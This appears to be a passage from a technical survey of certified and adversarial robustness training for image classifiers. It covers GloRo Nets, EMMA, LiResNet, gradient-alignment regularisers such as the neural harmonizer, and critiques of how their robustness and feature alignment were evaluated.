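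| Dataset | Highest rate found, as a share of the limit: standard network | Same share: GloRo Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.26% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.009% | 70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.002% | 47% |

Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The search can miss faster changes, so the true shares may be higher. These ratios are more informative than the constants, because rescaling a network's scores changes its constant without making any predicted label harder to change.

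*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* also compared the global limit with rates of change near individual images. The local rates reached 6% to 35% of the limit in GloRo Nets and almost 0% in standard networks. Because of the remaining gap, GloRo Nets will still abstain on some images whose labels are safe.

### Training a network that can be certified

The simplest GloRo loss treats $\perp$ as an extra class in the cross-entropy. No training image has that label, so training pushes $f_\perp$ down by widening the margin or reducing the Lipschitz constant. However, only the most threatening rival class determines $f_\perp$, and that class can keep changing.

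Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, found that for the first 100 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, the most threatening class changed between passes for more than 30% of images. On CIFAR-10 the share was about 10%. Their remedy, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), acts on all the rivals at once. For an image with correct class $y$, the loss is

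$$-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)+\tilde\varepsilon_iK_{yi}}},\qquad \tilde\varepsilon_i=\min\!\Big(\varepsilon,\ \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{f_y(x)-f_i(x)}{K_{yi}}\Big)\Big)$$

with $\tilde\varepsilon_y=0$. The fraction in the second formula is the radius already certified against class $i$. Suppose the correct class scores 5.0, its rivals score 4.0 and 3.0, and both constants are 10. The certified radii are 0.1 and 0.2, and EMMA caps the second at the target of 0.141. It therefore raises the rivals' scores to 5.0 and 4.41, and the loss is 0.94 instead of the ordinary 0.41. If a rival already beats the correct class, its radius is zero and its score enters the loss unchanged, so training deals with the wrong answer before asking for a certificate.

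The researchers also redesigned the residual blocks that make very deep networks trainable. An ordinary block adds its input $x$ to the output of a small network $g(x)$. The usual upper bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is one plus the constant of $g$, which can be far too high. If $g(x)=-0.5x$, for example, the bound is 1.5, but the block halves its input, so its true constant is 0.5. The new architecture, LiResNet, uses a linear $g$, so the constant of the whole block can be computed directly. Wang reports that, with 18 blocks on CIFAR-10, LiResNet reaches 81.0% clean and 66.6% certified accuracy, compared with 73.9% and 60.1% for an ordinary residual network.

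EMMA did not improve every result. The table compares it with a version of TRADES adapted to GloRo Nets, using the same LiResNet architecture and a certified L2 radius of 36/255 (0.141).

| Dataset | TRADES version, clean | TRADES version, certified | EMMA, clean | EMMA, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 66.2% | 80.4% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.8% | 37.3% | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.8% | 28.8% | 43.6% | 30.0% |

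EMMA lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points and raised certified accuracy by half a point on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raised certified accuracy by 1.2 points.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the largest GloRo Net reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141. Hu and colleagues describe this as the first time a fast, deterministic certification method had worked on ImageNet. The ordinary ResNet50 in Wang's survey had a clean accuracy of 76.1%, so the certified network was about 30 points less accurate on clean images, though the two architectures differ.

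The certified radius is also very small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation of length 0.141 changes each value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 14.2%. The ViT-L16 trained with TrH was 47.0% accurate under L2 attacks of up to 3.0, but there is no proof that stronger attacks within that limit would fail. It also has no GloRo certificate, because the usual form of transformer attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

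Wang also attacked GloRo Nets on smaller images, which shows more clearly how much the proof understates their robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, one network had 40.7% accuracy on clean images, 36.3% under attack and 29.2% certified accuracy, so the proof understates its robust accuracy by at most about seven points. The attack lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points, so most of this network's disadvantage against an ordinary classifier is already present on clean images.

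Some of the difficulty comes from the task. Wang points out that many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and some have wrong labels. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, it is reasonable for a network to score both classes high, but a certificate requires one score to be clearly higher than the other.

GloRo Nets compare more favourably with earlier certified networks. On MNIST, with the same architecture and a radius of 1.58, a GloRo Net reached 97.0% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy, while BCP reached 92.4% and 47.9%. Randomised smoothing certifies more ImageNet photographs than GloRo at the same radius, but its guarantee can be false about 0.1% of the time, and that failure rate requires 100,000 extra runs of the network per image.

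The ImageNet results for TrH and GloRo were records when they appeared in 2022 and 2023, but they don't show the best accuracy available in 2026. Certified training has since moved to much larger networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales it to a billion parameters and still uses the EMMA loss. For Tiny-ImageNet, it lists several earlier methods, including BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025. BRONet has 41.2% clean accuracy and 29.0% certified accuracy at the smallest radius, compared with 40.9% and 26.2% for a LiResNet. But Wang had reported 29.2% certified accuracy for his own LiResNet at a radius of 0.141. If the radii match, BRONet's apparent gain of almost three points disappears when his figure is the baseline.

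### Certified answers to meaningless pictures

The digit classifier that labelled noisy pictures of an anchor as 4, 6 and 9 was a GloRo Net. A GloRo Net can abstain, but whether it does depends only on the margin, the Lipschitz constant and the radius. With a constant of 10 and a radius of 0.141, it labels any picture whose margin exceeds 1.41, even one that looks nothing like a digit.

Wang traces the problem to decision boundaries that extend indefinitely. The region labelled "4" has no outer edge, so a picture can lie deep inside it and still be far from any real 4. To close the regions off, he proposes Centroid Nets, which represent each class by one or more typical points, called centroids, in the network's internal space. If an image lies at distance $d_1$ from the nearest centroid and $d_2$ from the nearest one of a different class, the network answers only if

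$$d_2-d_1\ \ge\ \eta\,(d_1+d_2)$$

With $\eta=0.2$, distances of 1 and 3 pass because their difference, 2, is greater than 0.8. Distances of 101 and 103 fail because the same difference is less than 40.8, so the network rejects an image that is far from every class centroid. Distances of 1.0 and 1.2 also fail because the image is nearly as close to another class. Wang demonstrated the method only on the Two Moons dataset. On photographs, the method would also need an internal space that keeps unfamiliar objects away from the centroids, and a network that relies on blankets to recognize cats might place an empty blanket close to the "cat" centroid.

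### Whether the new networks are better aligned

Wang built these methods to improve feature alignment, but he does not report locality for any network trained with TrH, or for any GloRo Net. In the chapters on the two methods, he measures accuracy, robustness and the computation required, and he adds no locality scores in the concluding chapter or the appendices. He opens the GloRo chapter by announcing a comparison of locality between provably and empirically robust networks, but the comparison does not appear. The contributions listed in the published papers, by Wang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, also concern accuracy and computation, not locality.

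The expectation that alignment improved therefore rests on the earlier trend across four adversarially trained networks, none of which used TrH or GloRo. Applying that trend to GloRo Nets is especially doubtful. Their training should make gradients smaller and smoother, but this does not stop a network from using the background. The training also targets L2 perturbations, which Moayeri and colleagues linked to the larger increase in background reliance. Wang could have tested the TrH networks with his existing tools by computing locality for the same ViT-L16 with and without the penalty.

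## Training experiments that target the features themselves

TrH and GloRo Nets are designed to make a network robust, and feature alignment is expected to follow. Other methods use a regulariser to push the gradients or internal features directly towards a target, which can be a human annotation, another image, the output of a generative model or something the network itself computes.

Attributions and most attacks use gradients as a guide to how a network behaves, but training can change a gradient while barely changing the behaviour. For example, the toy cat score from the introduction was 0.2 × face + 0.9 × blanket. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000 × face) changes the score by at most 0.01, but the gradient for the face then ranges from −9.8 to 10.2. At most brightness levels, a saliency map would highlight the face, although the score still depends mainly on the blanket.

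### Uninformative gradients

Gradients are uninformative if they don't lead an attack to nearby adversarial perturbations. Suppose a network rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. At a brightness of 0.42, a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising a pixel from 0.449 to 0.451, about half a step on the 0 to 255 scale, changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5. Accuracy under PGD could therefore be high even though tiny perturbations fool the network.

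Warning signs in published results include an attack without gradients that succeeds more often than PGD, accuracy that rises when an attack takes more steps, and very different results from two gradient attacks that use different losses.

AutoAttack reduces the risk by combining four attacks. APGD, targeted APGD and FAB use gradients, while Square uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail, so accuracy under AutoAttack can't exceed the lowest of the four separate accuracies. An adaptive attack is a stricter test because the attacker designs it for the particular defence. *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and colleagues, 2026) points out that adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that add randomness to a network.

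### Keeping gradients off the background

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise gradients in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. Their regulariser for one image is

$$\lambda\sum_j\Big(M_j\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\sum_k\log p_k(x)\Big)^2$$

where $M_j$ is 1 for pixels the network should ignore and 0 elsewhere, and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The penalty doesn't say which of the remaining pixels the network should use.

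Because of the sum over classes, the penalty can be zero even when the network's scores depend strongly on the background. With two classes, the gradient inside the brackets equals $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. The penalty is therefore zero for any input where $p=0.5$.

The energy loss of Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, turns precision locality into a training target. It needs only a bounding box:

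$$L_{\text{energy}}=-\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{box}}A^+_j}{\sum_jA^+_j}$$

Of the two regularisers, only the Ross penalty counts negative values. Suppose two background pixels have gradients of +3 and −1, and the energy loss uses these gradients as its attributions. With $\lambda=1$, the Ross penalty is 9 + 1 = 10. If the second gradient becomes −100, the penalty rises to 10,009 but the energy loss stays the same. A network trained with the energy loss could therefore learn to use the background as evidence against a class without increasing that loss.

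A network can lower the Ross penalty by becoming less sensitive everywhere, since halving every gradient cuts the penalty to a quarter. The energy loss depends only on how the positive attribution is distributed, so shrinking all the gradients equally does not lower it.

Neither regulariser guarantees that the network ignores the background. A gradient can be zero at a pixel that determines the whole score, as in the earlier one-pixel example, so a network could have a low Ross penalty and still rely on the blanket. Precision locality is also a poor test of a network trained with the energy loss, because training raised it directly. Replacing the background and counting the errors would be more informative.

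### Matching gradients to human importance maps

A box or mask only rules regions out. The neural harmonizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced, also uses information about which parts of the object matter, by training a network's saliency maps to resemble ClickMe maps. The full loss is

$$\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+-\big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+\Big\|_2+\mathrm{CE}+\lambda_2\|\theta\|_2^2$$

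Here $g$ is the saliency map and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes, so the comparison covers both coarse and fine detail. The function $z$ subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, which limits the comparison to areas where at least one map is above its own average. The last two terms are ordinary cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights.

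An invented image with four pixels shows what the first term rewards at a single size:

| Map | After standardising and removing negatives | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Human map (1, 1, 1, 5) | (0, 0, 0, 1.73) | 0 |
| Gradient (10, 10, 10, 50) | (0, 0, 0, 1.73) | 0 |
| Gradient (0, 0, 0, 0.004) | (0, 0, 0, 1.73) | 0 |
| Gradient (5, 1, 1, 1) | (1.73, 0, 0, 0) | 2.45 |

The loss depends on the pattern of the gradient, not on its size. Fel and colleagues chose this design to avoid optimisation problems on large datasets. The design also means the regulariser doesn't make a network robust simply by shrinking its gradients, as a penalty on gradient size can.

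Linsley and colleagues used the same method to train 14 networks on ImageNet. For images without a ClickMe map, they used only the ordinary classification loss. The table includes the four architectures they trained once, and the weakest and strongest settings of the two they trained several times.

| Harmonised network | Setting of λ | Clean accuracy | Alignment with ClickMe maps |
|---|---|---|---|
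| VGG16 | 2 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet50 | 2 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B16 | 5 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ConvNext Tiny | 1 | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| ConvNext Tiny | 10 | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 1 | 78.6% | 45.3% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 10 | 78.1% | 59.0% |

Increasing λ tenfold lowered clean accuracy by about half a point in both ConvNext and MaxViT, but it raised alignment only in MaxViT.

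### What harmonisation does to accuracy

Fel and colleagues report that harmonised versions of VGG16, ResNet50, ViT and EfficientNet-B0 were all more accurate than versions trained only to classify. Harmonisation therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy when the rest of the training stays the same.

Harmonised networks compare less favourably with other published networks. Compared with the standard versions in Wang's locality survey, the harmonised ResNet50 is about one percentage point more accurate, the harmonised VGG16 is about two points less accurate, and the harmonised ViT-B16 is more than five points less accurate. Much of the ViT-B16 gap may come from the standard network's extra training data, since Linsley and colleagues did not harmonise networks that had already trained on other datasets. But someone choosing a classifier today would compare a harmonised network with the best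 one available, and using the harmonizer on that network's training data would require human maps of those images.

### Whether the features changed or only the gradients

Among the 84 unharmonised networks that Fel and colleagues compared, DenseNet121 had the best alignment, at 38%. They divided each network's average correlation by the agreement between groups of people, which was 0.66. If Linsley and colleagues used the same scale, all their harmonised networks scored higher, from 45.0% to 74.5%.

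This gain can't come entirely from learning that players tend to paint near the middle of the frame. Fel and colleagues used the average ClickMe map as a control, and 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than it did. The control must therefore have scored below 38%, which is lower than any harmonised network.

However, training and evaluation both compared saliency maps with ClickMe maps. Fel and colleagues evaluated on images from outside the training set, which rules out memorised maps, but a network could still learn to produce human-looking gradients while its labels depend on other features, as in the sine wave example. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so contrived, but the loss doesn't prevent milder versions.

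Clicktionary provides a slightly more independent check because its maps cover 200 images that aren't in ClickMe. Harmonised versions of VGG16, ResNet50, MobileNetV1 and EfficientNet-B0 also aligned better with these maps than the ordinary versions did, though the comparison still relied on saliency maps.

Fel and colleagues also tested recognition directly by showing 199 people pictures of animals and other objects with only part of each image visible, from 1% to 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had considered important. Participants had 550 milliseconds to see each picture and decide whether it contained an animal. Giving a network the same partly hidden pictures shows, without using its gradients, how its answers depend on those pixels. Such results are better evidence about features than a correlation between maps, although the choice of pixels to reveal still came from a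 painting game.

### Are harmonised networks robust?

Linsley and colleagues compared a harmonised ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one. The harmonised network had an average perturbation tolerance of 14.69, about 61% of the adversarially trained network's 23.95, but was about 14% more accurate on clean images.

These figures come from the three-step L2 attack described earlier, which can overestimate tolerance. The regulariser trains the gradients that PGD follows, so part of the apparent gain could come from gradients that are harder to exploit in three steps. Linsley and colleagues did not design an attack for harmonised networks, and they gave no separate result for these networks in their check with the Carlini-Wagner attack. They also did not report accuracy under AutoAttack or at any fixed perturbation limit, so we can't yet tell how robust these networks are by the usual standard.

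Harmonisation had a clearer effect on where perturbations fell. On average, the harmonised networks had significantly higher adversarial alignment than the best-aligned network without harmonisation. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

But these perturbations follow gradients, and training with the harmonizer had made those gradients large where people painted. The attacks show that changes to the face can flip the label, which a saliency map alone can't establish, but they don't rule out that changes to the background could flip it too. An attack confined to the background would test this, since a network that relied on the object should need a much larger perturbation there.

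Feng and colleagues later reported that harmonisation improved both tolerance and alignment. Their comparison also depends on perturbations and human maps, so the same questions remain.

### Gradients that point towards another class

Human maps are expensive to collect, and they show where a feature is but not how the pixels should change. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, used pictures as targets instead. They asked whether training for perceptually aligned gradients would produce robustness, without any adversarial examples. For an image $x$ with $C$ possible classes, their loss is

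$$\mathrm{CE}+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_xf_k(x),\,g_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradient of class $k$'s score points in the same direction as the target $g_k(x)$, whatever its length. Ganz and colleagues tried four targets. Three of them point from the image towards an example $r_k$ of class $k$, so that $g_k(x)=r_k-x$:

- One image uses the same arbitrary training picture of class $k$ every time.
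- Class mean uses the average of all training pictures of class $k$.
- Nearest neighbour uses the most similar picture from a sample of class $k$.

The fourth target comes from a diffusion model. It subtracts the model's estimate of how to make a noisy version $x_t$ of the image more typical of all images from its estimate of how to make it more typical of class $k$:

$$g_k(x)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid k)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$$

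This is the ideal classifier's gradient on the noisy image, including the second term that Srinivas and colleagues' proxy leaves out. With too little noise, the two estimates are almost identical, and with too much, the result has little to do with the original image.

Ganz and colleagues evaluated every network with AutoAttack. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The vision transformer in these results was small and was trained from scratch.

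| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-18, class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18, nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
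| ResNet-18, adversarial training, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Transformer, standard | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Transformer, one image | 78.1% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Transformer, diffusion model | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Transformer, adversarial training, L2 | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| Transformer, adversarial training, L∞ | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

All four targets made the ResNet-18 much more robust, but the diffusion target lowered its clean accuracy by 15 points. Adversarial training against L2 perturbations lowered it by about seven points and gave higher L2 robustness. In the transformer, the diffusion target raised clean accuracy by five points over standard training. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the regulariser helps because CIFAR-10 is small for such a flexible network. That makes standard and adversarial training from scratch weak baselines for the transformer.

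The other datasets show a similar dependence on the baseline:

| Dataset, ResNet-18 | Standard, clean | Diffusion target, clean | Diffusion target, robust to L2 | L2 adversarial training, clean | L2 adversarial training, robust to L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 82.6% | 74.8% | 66.0% | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 55.9% | 29.3% | 58.1% | 30.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 61.2% | 57.4% | 25.2% | – | – |

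The diffusion target's largest advantage over adversarial training was on STL, a dataset of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images. Adversarial training usually needs a lot of data, and on STL it lost almost 28 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many training images, adversarial training was slightly better than the diffusion target on both measures.

### Did aligned gradients cause the robustness?

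Uninformative gradients probably don't explain most of these results. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, and when the L2 limit doubled to 1.0, accuracy fell as expected, from 55.4% to 30.4% for the ResNet-18 trained with the diffusion target. The network adversarially trained at 0.5 scored 18.8% at the doubled limit. Ganz and colleagues also tested changes such as blurring and reduced contrast, and their network resisted both better than the adversarially trained one. They used only standard attacks, so an attack designed around the cosine loss could still find more errors.

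It is less clear that the gradients helped because they were meaningful to people. The one-image target trains every gradient for "horse" to point towards the same arbitrary horse picture, background included. The ResNet-18 trained this way still reached 46.6% robust accuracy, about 84% of what the diffusion target achieved. The picture does show features of the class, but subtracting one whole photograph from another marks them only crudely.

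Smoothness is another possible cause. The directions towards the horse picture are nearly the same for any two similar images, so a network that learns this pattern has gradients that change slowly. Wang's theory and the experiments of Helland and VanHoudnos suggest that smoothness matters for robust networks too. Ganz and colleagues found that a higher λ gave better-looking gradients and more robustness, but the stronger penalty could also have made the network smoother. Training towards targets that are equally smooth but unrelated to the class would help separate the two explanations.

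They also judged alignment by eye, using images changed over many steps to raise the score of another class. These changes follow the gradients that the loss had trained, so this again evaluates the trained quantity. It doesn't test whether the network depends on the object, and even a perfect diffusion target would include any background that helps predict the label.

Adding the regulariser to adversarial training is the more relevant comparison for readers who already use adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues added it to adversarial training on a ResNet-18 and to TRADES on a larger Wide ResNet, again using CIFAR-10 and evaluating with AutoAttack.

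| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, L2, with gradient targets | 85.5% | 61.7% | 23.5% |
| TRADES, L∞ | 83.0% | 57.4% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, L∞, with gradient targets | 84.6% | 62.7% | 45.8% |

With TRADES, all three accuracies rose. With adversarial training, robustness to the L2 attack used in training rose by less than a point, and clean accuracy fell by slightly more than that. Both networks gained more robustness to the kind of attack they had not trained on than to the kind they had. These gains are modest, but the baseline was already a robust network and the attack used to measure them was strong.

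The target gradients can also come from a robust network. In *What it thinks is important is important* (2020), Chan, Tay and Ong trained a student network to have gradients like those of a robust teacher. Ganz and colleagues exclude this approach from their test because the teacher's gradients already reflect adversarial training, so a robust student wouldn't show that aligned gradients are enough to make a network robust.

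### Matching clean and attacked images

Some regularisers compare a network only with itself. For example, they can penalise differences between the network's attention maps, which show where its internal activity is strongest, for an image and its attacked version. This encourages stability, but if the image shows a cat on a blanket, a network that attends to the blanket in both versions incurs no penalty, and the loss would even discourage it from moving its attention to the cat in only one of them.

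Adversarial Feature Alignment (AFA), from Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, matches internal features instead. This is the unrelated sense of "feature alignment" mentioned in the introduction. The aim is for images of the same class to have similar features in the network's second-to-last layer, even under attack. Let $u'_i$ be the rescaled features of an attacked image and $u_a$ those of a clean image in the same batch. The loss for image $i$ is

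$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{s\in S_i}\log\frac{e^{u'_i\cdot u_s/\tau}}{\sum_a e^{u'_i\cdot u_a/\tau}}$$

where $S_i$ contains the clean images of the same class and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar features from dissimilar ones.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and the batch contains one other cat and one dog. If the attacked cat's features have a similarity of 0.9 to the other cat's and 0.1 to the dog's, the loss is 0.18. It rises to 1.78 if the attack reverses those similarities. AFA is a form of adversarial training because an inner search finds perturbations that raise this loss and training lowers it. Park and colleagues then train the final layer separately on attacked images.

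The class labels are the only information from humans in the loss, so if every cat in the dataset lies on a blanket, a network could recognize the cats by their blankets and do well.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. The last two rows are for a larger network trained with a million extra images generated by a diffusion model.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
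|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 83.8% | 49.2% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES, weight 6 | 80.8% | 51.2% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.4% | 54.7% | 49.6% |
| ResNet-18, AFA | 91.0% | 57.8% | 52.1% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES and generated images | 90.9% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| Wide ResNet, the same with AFA | 91.8% | 64.3% | 62.9% |

On the ResNet-18, AFA lowered clean accuracy by only 1.9 points compared with standard training and was more robust than every other method in the table. Its clean accuracy was only 0.9 points higher than the strongest baseline's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly lower. On CIFAR-100, AFA reduced a ResNet-18's clean accuracy much more, from 75.1% to 66.1%.

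Park and colleagues found that AFA's accuracy rose slightly when PGD took more steps. A longer attack should do at least as much harm, so this result suggests that PGD overestimated AFA's robustness. AutoAttack caused more errors than PGD, but the difference was smaller for AFA than for ordinary adversarial training, so the main comparison doesn't depend on PGD alone.

An adaptive attack that used PGD to raise the AFA loss fooled the network on 29.0% of images, compared with 42.2% for ordinary PGD. Because it was the weaker attack, its failures are weak evidence that the defence works. An adaptive attack should be designed to change the label, but this one targeted only the internal features.

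Park and colleagues define a dataset as aligned if the smallest distance between classes exceeds the largest distance within a class. AFA improved both distances, but the features still didn't meet this definition, because the smallest distance between classes was 3.7 and the largest within a class was 18.1. The definition also doesn't involve the features people use.

### Matching gradients with the image

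DeepDefense trains gradients to point in the same direction as the network's own input. If $h_l$ is the input to layer $l$ and $L$ the classification loss, the total loss is

$$L+\sum_l\beta_l\left(1-\frac{\langle h_l,\nabla_{h_l}L\rangle}{\|h_l\|\,\|\nabla_{h_l}L\|}\right)$$

For the first layer, $h_l$ is the image itself. This resembles the gradient-image alignment that Etmann and colleagues measured, but it uses the gradient of the loss and keeps its sign.

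The argument for robustness is geometric. Suppose a two-pixel image is (3, 4) and the loss gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which points in the same direction. A small perturbation along (4, −3) is at right angles to both, so to a first approximation it leaves the loss unchanged. To raise the loss, an attacker would have to change the image along (3, 4), which mostly changes its contrast. Lin and colleagues argue that networks are naturally good at handling such changes. This reasoning applies only to very small perturbations, because the gradient can change direction as soon as an attack moves away from the original image.

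It also gives no reason to expect closer agreement with people. Lin and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so the target gradient is largest for black and white pixels and zero for mid-grey ones. For example, the target gradient would be larger on a white blanket than on a grey cat.

They tested the method on a small network with two convolutional layers, using CIFAR-10, and on a network without convolutions, using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. In the table, DeepDefense is the version that regularises several layers.

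| Dataset and training | PGD | APGD | Targeted APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 24.6% | 42.5% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepDefense | 74.6% | 57.8% | 19.4% | 57.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 20.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training | 60.7% | 42.1% | 38.2% | 64.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DeepDefense | 93.1% | 43.5% | 17.0% | 47.9% |

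On CIFAR-10, DeepDefense did about 15 points better than adversarial training under APGD but almost nine points worse under targeted APGD. Its regulariser shapes the gradient of the classification loss. The targeted attack optimises a different loss, so it may avoid the direction that training made unhelpful to an attacker.

The Fashion-MNIST results also suggest that DeepDefense's gradients are uninformative. Square, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 47.9%, while PGD left it at 93.1% with perturbations of similar average size. The two attacks gave much closer results on the adversarially trained network.

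Lin and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four components separately and did not report the combined accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it could be at most 19.4% for DeepDefense and 27.9% for adversarial training. The claim that DeepDefense is more robust therefore depends on the attack. The FAB results don't help settle the comparison, because FAB left even the standard CIFAR-10 network 98% accurate, while targeted APGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

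The regulariser also generalised poorly. In the first layer on CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the loss gradient and the image was 0.93 for training images but 0.54 for test images. For the adversarially trained network it was close to zero on both, so robustness doesn't require gradients that consistently point along the image. Positive and negative cosines from different images could cancel in that average, which is why Etmann and colleagues' absolute values can still rise with robustness.

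Lin and colleagues did not report accuracy on the full clean test set, so it is unknown whether the training reduces clean accuracy. They attacked only images that all the compared networks had classified correctly.
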